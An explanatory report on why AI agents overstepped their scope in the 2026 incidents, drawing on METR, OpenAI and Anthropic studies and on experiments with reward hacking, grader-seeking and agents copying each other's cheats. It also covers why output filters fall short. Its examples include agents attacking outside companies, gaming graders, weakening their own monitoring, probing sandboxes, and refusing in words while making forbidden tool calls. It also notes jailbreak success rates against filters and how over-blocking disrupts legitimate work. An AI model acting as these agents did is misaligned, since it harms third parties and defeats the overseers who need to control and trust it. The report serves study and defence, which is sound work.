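The evaluator METR studied what agents do inside the companies that build them, which experiments with invented funds and hospitals cannot show. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results.

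METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and cases of agents cheating in METR's own tests. It rated each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries, and for deceptiveness, meaning what the agent did to avoid detection or hide the evidence. Overreach in this sense is close to breaking a procedure, but it excludes cases where the agent simply lost sight of a rule, because the agent must have acted knowingly.

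Agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions", some of them egregious, to complete the task or appear to complete it. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, so the finding rests mainly on what agents had done in tests and at work.

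METR still concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. Their motive could have been to get help with a difficult task from extra unsupervised agents, rather than to gain power.

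The absence of reported power-seeking is reassuring, but the evidence is limited because companies can report only what they notice and the assessment came out before the Hugging Face attack.

### Changing the goal, the authorisation or the obstacle

A single run rarely shows which behaviour an agent is exhibiting. An agent that keeps sorting by year after the manager has changed her mind might have missed the message, be copying its earlier steps or be protecting the old goal. A tester can often tell these explanations apart by changing one thing and running the task again.

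Menon and colleagues had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal and ran it for 10 more. The GPT and Gemini models switched goals at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers could not tell whether those two had missed the new prompt or deliberately ignored it. Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it reasoned before acting, which suggests oversight or habit more than attachment to the old goal.

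None of these agents did anything to prevent the change, so the test found failures to update but not goal preservation. To test for preservation, a tester would have to let the agent learn of the change beforehand and give it some way to interfere. An agent that copied its old instructions somewhere safe, or blocked the new ones, would be protecting its goal rather than only persisting with it.

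It also matters who changes the goal, because continuing with the old one is a fault only if the new instruction came from someone entitled to give it. In another test, a user's message contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and standard Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. Harnesses usually give the system prompt priority, so the GPT models were right by that standard. In the office, though, an agent that ignored the manager's latest message would seem stubborn.

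A test of authorisation keeps the task and the folder the same and changes only whether the agent may open the folder. An agent that opens it when it has permission and asks when it does not is responding to the rule. An agent that opens it either way is breaking procedure, regardless of how hard it tries to finish the task. If it stops opening the folder without permission once someone repeats the rule, it had probably lost or misunderstood the instruction.

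Testers can also change the obstacle while keeping the rules fixed. Suppose the missing invoices turn up in a folder the agent may use. If it now leaves payroll alone, it probably broke the rule before because the task was difficult. If it opens payroll anyway, removing obstacles will not solve the problem. There were hints of both patterns in the UK AI Security Institute's July test. Some agents overstepped when they believed no permitted solution existed, and others did so when one was available.

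### "Rogue" or "obedient"?

Fortune and Scientific American ran headlines describing the 2026 incidents as agents going rogue, which suggests that the agents had adopted aims of their own. The opposite reading is that the agents were obedient, because someone told them to capture a flag and they did what they expected would achieve it. Anthropic leaned towards this reading in July, when it attributed its incidents mainly to operational failure.

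The word "obedient" fits these agents poorly because their instructions often included limits as well as objectives. OpenAI's long-running model broke one such limit when it posted its result on GitHub, and agents joined the Hugging Face attack knowing it was out of scope. Similarly, an employee who forges signatures to meet a sales target is pursuing the company's goal, but few employers would call that obedience.

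By September, Anthropic was describing its models' behaviour as misaligned but still confined to their tasks, which is a more accurate description of most of the incidents. The agents persisted and broke procedures, but there is no clear sign that they were protecting a goal from change. In October, OpenAI reported agents that had weakened their own monitoring. These are harder to classify, because less monitoring could help an agent either finish a task or avoid correction.

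How we interpret the agents' behavior affects which controls deserve the most effort. If the agents were only following instructions, most of the fixes are up to the people who set the tasks. They should state the scope, check that the task is possible and give the agent a working way to stop, which the agent in Anthropic's January incident lacked.

If the agents were misaligned within their tasks, better instructions will help less. An agent that interprets unclear evidence in whatever way lets it continue may interpret unclear instructions the same way. Developers would then also need to train agents to stop more readily, and to set limits that hold even when an agent's judgement is poor.

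An agent with lasting goals of its own would be even harder to control. It might behave well during testing and resist retraining, so developers could not rely as much on test results and would have to keep the controls out of its reach.

These possibilities are closer than they may seem. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about METR's findings, argues that only a gap in capability separates cheating to finish a task from undermining oversight to preserve autonomy. That overlooks a difference in aims, but the chess robot shows how cheating to finish a task could lead to undermining oversight. Being switched off would stop an agent from finishing its task, so a sufficiently persistent agent that was willing to break rules might resist it, even without a goal that outlasted the run. Evidence that an agent has no goals beyond its current task therefore does not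 establish that it will let someone interrupt that task.

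## Why do agents keep going when they should stop?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why agents keep going when they should stop. Some concern the task, some the agent's training and some what happens during a run. Several causes may act on the same agent at once, so it helps to ask how much of the behaviour would remain if a given cause were removed.

### Tasks that cannot be done

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to find 100 invoices from a supplier that sent only 60. The agent can report the shortfall or keep looking, and the longer it looks, the more likely it is to search places it should leave alone.

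OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as a main cause of the July attack. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) takes this as a sign that the agents were highly motivated to solve the hardest tasks. A simpler explanation is that agents stop when they solve a task, so those that cannot solve it run longer and have more time to come across a message board. OpenAI also reports that the agents behind the attack used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and that some turned to riskier strategies as they used more. If the extra time is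 the cause, a shorter limit on each run might help as much as removing the impossible tasks.

An impossible task was not enough to make an agent join in. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the board, so if OpenAI spread the tasks evenly, thousands of agents must have had an unsolved task and never posted. Difficulty also doesn't explain why agents that already had the correct flags spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. OpenAI attributes that to metagaming, reasoning about how a test or training process works in order to score higher.

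Experiments can separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of the agent's surroundings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) followed a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues and gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade the tricks that would pass it. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated.

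When Vaid told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when the instructions left that sentence out. The rule against cheating and the difficulty of the problem were the same in both cases. An impossible task therefore seems to be most dangerous when the agent also knows that a cheat would pass.

Anthropic saw related behaviour while training Claude Mythos 5. Some training tasks used mock websites with flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The model sometimes responded by making up data, guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other accounts' passwords, and justified this by pointing out that the website was not real. This happened in about 0.025% of training runs, or one in 4,000, but a developer may run a very large number of them.

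### Training that rewards cheating

A flawed training task can teach an agent to respond this way. Suppose a task has no honest solution, and the agent tries to cheat with probability p and succeeds with probability s. An honest attempt scores 0 and a successful cheat scores 1, so the expected reward is

(1 − p) × 0 + p × s = ps.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to raise the expected reward. On this task, it can raise the reward only by making the agent cheat more often or more skilfully. An agent that stops and reports the problem gets the same score as one that fails.

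OpenAI found signs of this when it reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. As the run went on, agents searched more often for hidden files and test code, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced the behaviour. In one case, an agent assigned to recreate a piece of software found a flaw in the testing interface. It briefly wondered whether copying the original was allowed, then reasoned, "We just need solve. Fine." It copied the original and earned a high reward.

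These records show that cheating was correlated with training, but not what the model would have been like without the flawed tasks. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, tested the effect of such tasks directly at Anthropic. They took a partly trained model the size of Claude Opus and trained it further on 80 real training environments known to be open to cheating. An environment is a set of tasks with a grader and the software the agent works in. They then tested the resulting model in simulations of the 2026 incidents.

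In a simplified version of the Hugging Face case, the agent had a hacking task with no honest solution and could find notes from other agents about attacking the company. The cheating-trained model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, though given the number of runs, the true rate could be from about 26% to 52%. None of Anthropic's eight production models did so, but they differ from the cheating-trained model in many ways besides that training. The model that Qi and colleagues started from is a better comparison, and it never made an unauthorised attack in any of the simulations.

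The model trained to cheat appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving could not raise its score, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself. In another simulation, though, it attacked an outside company's systems even after describing them as real. A model can therefore carry out this kind of attack without believing that nothing is real.

The experiment also used much more flawed training than a normal model gets. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a month-long review in which the company flagged more than 10% of its production environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Qi and colleagues used only environments that were open to cheating. In addition, another AI model simulated every outside system, and the attack required little skill.

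The result is harder to apply to Anthropic's own incidents. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real internet but scored zero in the Hugging Face simulation. Ordinary training may have left it with a weaker form of the same tendency that shows only in some situations, or the incident may have had another cause. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a "plausible risk factor", and Anthropic does not believe it is the only cause.

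Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in its production environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Outsiders cannot easily check this finding. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which tried to reproduce the result elsewhere, notes that other researchers have neither Claude's weights nor the details of its training.

### Working for the grader

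Cheating could be just a set of bad habits. A model might have learned to skip difficult tests without considering who checks them. Reward-seeking is broader. A reward-seeking model forms a picture of its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. It can look perfectly honest as long as it believes that honesty scores well, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that it is honest.

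Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what a model believed. A capable model might disbelieve a prompt that stated the grader's preference, or recognise it as a test, so they trained two copies of the same model on artificial documents written to look like ordinary papers, news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse.

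Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. A model with no interest in the grader should break the promise about equally often in either case. The shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls the difference the grader gap. For this test it is

grader gap = rate of broken promises if the grader rewards finishing − rate if the grader rewards honesty.

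The researchers ran the test on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. The late version broke its promise 87% and 9% of the time, respectively, a gap of 78 points. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, showed the same change between the early and late versions.

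This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, since both versions came from the same run. The late version broke its promises about as often before reading any of the documents, which suggests it already assumed graders reward finishing. But o3 is an old model, and these versions had not been through safety training, so we can learn little from these rates about the models people use today.

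Developers see the same tendency in less artificial settings. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that modern agents reason openly about fooling the grader and sometimes ignore instructions not to, even while referring to them.

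Reward-seeking explains well why the agents chose their target in July. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack during its busiest hour, and it classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. Reward-seeking explains less well why some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own run because the results would help the others. Many of these agents had already concluded that they could not pass, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." They had little to lose, but an agent interested only in its own score would still have had no reason to run the experiments.

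### Momentum

The causes described so far were in place before the run began. To find out what happened during a run, Anthropic used resampling. Researchers cut the record of an incident at a chosen point, change one thing in it, and let the same model continue from there many times. They also let the model continue many times from the unedited record, then compare how often it takes the harmful action in each case. They repeat the step because a model's output varies by chance, so the original run alone can't show how likely the action was.

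With this method, the model inherits everything the agent did before the cut, so earlier misbehavior may be part of why it misbehaves. In longer continuations, another AI model makes up the outside systems' responses, and an AI grader judges the results. Because of these limits, Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate.

In one experiment, the researchers inserted a user message into the Mythos 5 record shortly before a harmful action, reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in its context, the model stopped 90% of the time. That rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents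 it studied in depth.

The agent understood the instruction, since it usually obeyed when the instruction was recent. The experiment doesn't show why the reminder stopped working. The agent may have been continuing the pattern of its own recent actions, or the reminder may have had less influence as more text followed it. Each extra turn added both actions and text, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The filler test in the simulated investment fund favours the first, but it used much older models. Repeating Anthropic's test with a few turns of neutral text after the reminder would help show which is right.

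Mythos 5's answers about its conduct also changed during the run. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it committed to publishing the malicious package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, the figure had fallen to about 15%. Compaction had inconsistent effects, sending the figure close to zero the first time and raising it to around 40% the second.

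Momentum would matter a lot in ordinary work, where the manager's instructions usually come at the start and may be hundreds of turns old later in the day. However, Anthropic tested gaps of only three turns, in runs where the agent was already doing harm. An agent may follow an instruction more reliably when it has guided the work from the beginning than when it arrives halfway through an attack.

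### Explaining away the evidence

Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation while it attacked real systems. To find out whether it could have recognized that the systems were real, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the record. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run itself, the agent clearly identified only three results, or about 1%, as real. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the remaining 27%.

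The two figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly, but for the agent it counted only what the agent had volunteered during the run. The agent also had good reason to be sceptical at first, because its instructions said it had no internet access.

A rough calculation shows how that excuse weakens as independent results accumulate. Suppose the agent began with odds of 99 to 1 that everything was simulated, and each result was four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one such result, the probability that the system was real would be only about 4%, so dismissing it would be reasonable. After five independent results, the probability would be about 91%. The five results might not be independent, since an elaborate replica of the internet could produce them all, but the agent never systematically tried to find out.

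Anthropic's internal research model tested its surroundings but still wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. It read 31% of its observations as signs of the real internet, while a fresh copy shown the same observations one at a time read 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed that part of the run, the model made the same mistake 75% of the time, so the error was not a fluke.

These mistaken conclusions probably caused the internal model's attacks. It backed off in every replay when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the systems were real, and in none when they inserted a statement that the systems were simulated. By contrast, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, added evidence of realism raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

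Mythos 5's talk of simulation looks more like an excuse than a reason. It stopped using its original route only when a line stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays. It also admitted possible harm more often when told that no operator would read the answer (27% compared with 13%). Tools that read the model's internal activations gave some hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

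The habit may come from training. Much of an agent's training takes place on mock websites and applications, where an agent that thinks "this isn't real" is right. In one training run, Mythos 5 used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. But training did not clearly reward such reasoning. Milder forms, such as arguing that a shortcut technically follows the rules, appeared in roughly 2–4% of training runs for recent models and did not become more common as training went on.

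### Assuming permission

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When researchers paused the record and asked, it identified the company it was attacking as real in 89% of answers, but in 75% it also claimed to have permission. It usually assumed that the company had some arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

Resampling showed which of these beliefs affected the agent's behavior. The agent went on to interact with the company's systems in about 69% of replays of the unedited record. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. Adding a banner stating that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was read-only. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

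| Change to the Opus 4.7 record | Replays in which the agent interacted with the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing an established business | 67% |
| Banner forbidding access | 23% |
| Operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 also knew enough to stop, but it rarely considered whether it had permission unless someone asked. When asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the agent conceded every time that the permission did not cover that system. Without being asked, it questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays.

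The experiment does not fully separate a mistaken belief about permission from a willingness to obey the latest prohibition. The banner and the note corrected the belief, but they were also new instructions, like the scope reminder that stopped Mythos 5. It is unknown whether their effect would have faded after a few turns.

A mistaken belief that they had permission also does little to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. One of them noted in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Many others knew this too and took part anyway.

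### Copying other agents

One agent in that attack hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead, although the other agent had no more authority than the first. A different agent gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for carrying on.

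Wijk and colleagues found that the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% once one of them had shown that a way in worked. This looks like imitation, but the agents might also have acted alike without influencing one another, because most of them ran on the same model, had similar tasks and learned of the same opportunity at the same time.

Vaid's experiments, which involved 20,111 agents, can distinguish these. Agents in a team could read a shared record of their teammates' code before submitting their own. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The faulty test and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

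Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one version, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when nobody had yet accepted the cheat, but once the record showed it as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

Vaid offers two explanations. The accepted label may act as permission, which agents often mentioned in their reasoning. Or the teammate's code may show agents how to pass a test that honest code always fails. Both seem to contribute. Changing only the label changed how many agents copied the cheat, so permission matters. But many agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that a working method is often enough.

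To study larger groups, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. None of the work was labelled, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Agents carried the habit over to new work only under some conditions. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference largely disappeared. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The behaviour seems to carry over much more reliably through an agent's context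 than through a short handover.

Not every model copies the cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They show that cheating can spread quickly among agents running some models, but not how often a first cheat appears in a working office.

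Contagion cannot explain Anthropic's incidents, in which each agent worked alone. It also cannot explain how the first agent started misusing OpenAI's package server.

### Why no single root cause has emerged

Anthropic searched its models and training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Causes are hard to identify partly because the evidence comes from different models in different situations. The best experiment on cheating in training used a specially made Claude model, the best one on reward-seeking used early versions of o3, and the best one on imitation mostly used GPT-5.6 Luna, which took no recorded part in the July incidents. Each experiment shows that a cause can produce this kind of behaviour, but not how much that cause contributed to a particular attack.

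The causes also interact, so their contributions need not add up to 100%. Suppose an agent attacks an outsider only if its task is impossible and its training has taught it to cheat. Making the task possible would prevent every attack, and so would training that didn't teach it to cheat. Each cause would then account for 100% of the attacks, and it wouldn't be useful to ask which was the real one. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and system prompt that ChatGPT's users get. The weights were the same, so a disposition learned in training may appear only in some environments.

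Agents' own explanations cannot settle why they keep going, because an agent that reasons in a biased way will probably explain itself in a biased way too. Anthropic relied on such explanations in its first report and later regretted it. Outside investigators have had a different problem, since the questions that Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to study did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

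In a more decisive experiment, researchers would train otherwise identical models with and without the flawed environments. They would then have each model attempt possible and impossible tasks, both alone and alongside agents that cheat, and see which combinations lead it to misbehave. At present, only the companies that train the models could run this experiment at full scale.

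## Why is filtering outputs not enough?

If Anthropic had left its output filters on, they would probably have stopped the break-ins it disclosed in 2026. But those filters detect hacking, and an agent can exceed its permissions without hacking anything.

### The case for filters

In September, Anthropic replayed the three incidents it had studied in depth through the hacking classifiers of Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every classifier raised a flag within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. Anthropic then scored the agents' actions alone to see whether those would also have been flagged. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident. One flag is enough to end a session, so the classifiers would have stopped every attack early.

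Many of those flags came while the agent was still attacking its assigned target, before it had reached the public internet. The classifiers would therefore have ended the exercise whether or not the agent later overstepped. The replay is strong evidence that the classifiers detect hacking, but it provides no evidence that they can distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one.

Filters also hold up fairly well against people who try to defeat them. According to The Hacker News (2026), an outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, even when the tester tried 30 publicly known ways around safeguards. Anthropic's own automated attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back and retry after each block. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8, SC Media reports. Most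 of the tasks in that test were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen anyone succeed at a more complex and realistic one.

The classifiers that guard against weapons requests have been tested the most thoroughly. Anthropic reports that people paid to attack the latest version found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 in 695,000 attempts for the previous generation. At that older rate, 198,000 attempts would find three or four weaknesses on average, and the chance of finding no more than one would be about 12%. The new version is probably better, but the comparison depends on very few weaknesses.

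### What filters cost

The latest system for filtering weapons-related requests refuses 87% fewer harmless queries than the first generation did. Hacking is harder to filter because defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques. Anthropic therefore adds a safety margin, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic adds that making any model fully robust to such techniques is "probably impossible".

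It is hard to work out from the published figures how much the safeguards disrupt legitimate use. According to The Hacker News, the figure Anthropic gave at Fable 5's launch, under 5% of sessions, includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on disruption and not a false alarm rate. An average also hides large differences between users. In independent tests described in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards cut Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%.

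In a test of agents covered in the same article, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled itself, 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to an older model, and 22.0% overall. These rates imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, at least three times the rate for ordinary sessions.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards still fire more often than those of Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the current arrangement. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong filters for hacking and biology, while organisations that pass a check can apply for Mythos 5.2, a less restricted version of the same model.

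### Acceptable steps that add up to a forbidden result

Suppose an office agent copies a payroll summary into a project folder because it needs the figures for a budget. An hour later, it gives an outside contractor access to the folder, as the manager asked. Both steps are within the agent's permissions and neither contains prohibited content, but the contractor can now read everyone's salary.

OpenAI drew a similar lesson after its long-running model disguised a login credential to get past a scanner. It concluded that developers of such models must consider both whether each action is acceptable and what outcome the sequence of actions is leading to.

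This is a good argument against a filter that checks one step at a time. But newer classifiers already read a response together with its prompt, and a developer could have one read the whole run, as in trajectory monitoring. Even then, the filter would also need information that the manager objects to contractors seeing salaries.

The argument also does little to explain the hacking incidents, in which a large share of the individual turns looked suspicious even without context. It matters more for ordinary office work, where a harmful sequence may contain no suspicious steps.

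### Permission is often missing from the text

Security professionals break into systems every day with the owners' consent. Anthropic puts this work in a category called high-risk dual use, and says the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Its classifiers cannot reliably determine either, so Anthropic decided to block the whole category for Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users.

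Even a perfect classifier would not remove this difficulty. If two agents issue the same command to open the same folder, one with permission and one without, a filter that checks only the command must give both the same score, so it can only block both or allow both. More training will not help, because the command doesn't show whether the agent has permission.

A developer could supply the missing fact by giving the filter a list of the systems the agent may use, but someone has to write that list, and none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. Asking the agent is a poor substitute. When Anthropic asked the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 whether it was authorised to access the outside machines it was breaking into, it said yes every time.

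Checking users' identities lets a security firm do legitimate work without constant blocks, but Anthropic learns only about the firm, not about what its agent will do. An approved user's agent could still attack the wrong company, with fewer filters to stop it.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A filter on an agent's final answer comes too late if the agent has already sent the email or deleted the file. The answer may also misrepresent what the agent did. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in settings such as a pharmaceutical company and a school, then tried to persuade them to do forbidden things such as exporting patients' data. They scored the tool calls and the final written answer separately.

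Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, in 219 runs (about 5% of the total) a model refused in writing but had also made a forbidden call. The problem was worst for GPT-5.2 when the prompt encouraged tool use. It made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs (79%) where it refused in writing, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same prompt.

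GPT-5.2 masked sensitive details such as social security numbers in some of its answers but included the real values in its tool calls. A filter that searched those answers for personal data would have found nothing to block.

One of Sonnet 4.5's runs failed differently. The model recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it and decided not to help, but then requested four passwords and keys for live systems, reasoning that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The controls did block the requests in that run, but the model would have relied on them even if nobody had set them up.

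The experiment probably overstates how often models say one thing while doing another, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the answer that came after all the tool calls. A model might have opened a record, realised its mistake and then refused, though refusing at that point is still too late if the record is confidential. Sonnet 4.5's good results are also largely due to caution, since it used no tools in 74% of runs with a neutral prompt. When the six models did use tools under that prompt, each avoided forbidden calls in at most 24% of runs.

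*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in chat also avoid unsafe actions when they have tools. The study gave five models with public weights each harmful request twice, once in plain chat and once with tools available. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call. Command R had the lowest rate partly because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe.

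Adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. The requests in the tool version mentioned specific tools, so their wording may explain some of the difference from the chat version. These five models are also much weaker than the ones in the July incidents.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for a cause in the models' internal activations, where earlier research had linked a particular pattern to refusal. This pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and a weaker pattern predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. Restoring it to its strength in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model stopped calling tools altogether. Refusing in chat and holding back from an action seem to share part of a mechanism.

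*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also describes models that declined a request in words after they had already issued a call to retrieve information, at a rate of 33.6% across seven models. In a small pilot, training models to refuse in writing sometimes carried over to their tool calls. It didn't work well for every model, and two also stopped using the tool for harmless requests.

The three experiments undermine the common safety-testing shortcut of checking that a model refuses in chat and assuming it will behave the same way as an agent. They all used harmful requests, so they do not measure how often an agent oversteps during a harmless task.

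A filter can avoid the timing problem if it checks tool calls as well as prose and the harness waits for its result before running the command. This makes the filter a form of action review, but it still has to determine whether the agent had permission.

### Subjects outside the filter's list

A filter covers only the subjects on its list, and an agent can break a procedure while doing work outside that list. For example, Anthropic does not intend its hacking classifiers to block debugging, fixing code, or general administration of networks and cloud services. Fraud without a hacking element and web scraping are also outside their scope, though other classifiers cover some of these areas.

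Anthropic tested whether models would try to cross a sandbox boundary during simulated tasks in software engineering, data engineering and running computer systems. The models could not complete any of the tasks without probing or breaking the boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These rates are weak evidence about everyday use, because every task was impossible within the rules. But they show that agents try to cross boundaries in coding tasks as well as hacking tasks, and that newer models can do so much less often.

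A hacking classifier might still have caught some of these attempts, since escaping from a container (a common type of sandbox) is on Anthropic's list of high-risk activities. Anthropic's replay covered only the hacking incidents, so it does not establish how well the classifiers would do on these attempts. In the case of OpenAI's NanoGPT model, a classifier could plausibly have flagged the model's hour-long search for a weakness in its sandbox, but it would have had no reason to flag the post on GitHub, which was an ordinary code submission except that it broke an instruction.

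Developers can add more subjects to the filter's list, but a list of subjects can't define what is out of scope, because the same file might be open to one agent and off limits to another, or off limits to the same agent a day later.

### One false alarm in 1,000

Suppose a filter checks every action and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a conversation of ten messages, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%. An agent working for a day might take 2,000 actions. If each false alarm is independent of the others, the chance of at least one during the run is

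1 − (1 − 0.001)^2000 ≈ 0.86,

or about 86%, and the average run would have two. To reduce the chance to 5%, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 39,000.

False alarms are unlikely to be fully independent. A filter that misclassifies one step of a network repair as an attack will probably misclassify the next step too. The average would still be two false alarms per run, but they would be concentrated in fewer runs, and most would affect people whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

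A false alarm that ends an agent's session can waste hours of work, while in a chat the user usually spends only a minute rephrasing a question. At these rates, a company that started 100 such runs a week would lose about 86 of them. It would soon want to raise the filter's threshold, exempt certain tools or turn the filter off, all of which let more harmful actions through. Anthropic accepted a trade-off like this in the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions. The full system interrupts users far less than its fast first stage would alone, but it misses more than twice as many overeager actions.

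Developers respond to this pressure. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately conservative. It has since been tuning them to interrupt less, and says this has not weakened them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then loosened the filter. Developers can also face pressure to tighten their filters, as in June, when Anthropic accepted more false alarms to close the gap that Amazon had found.

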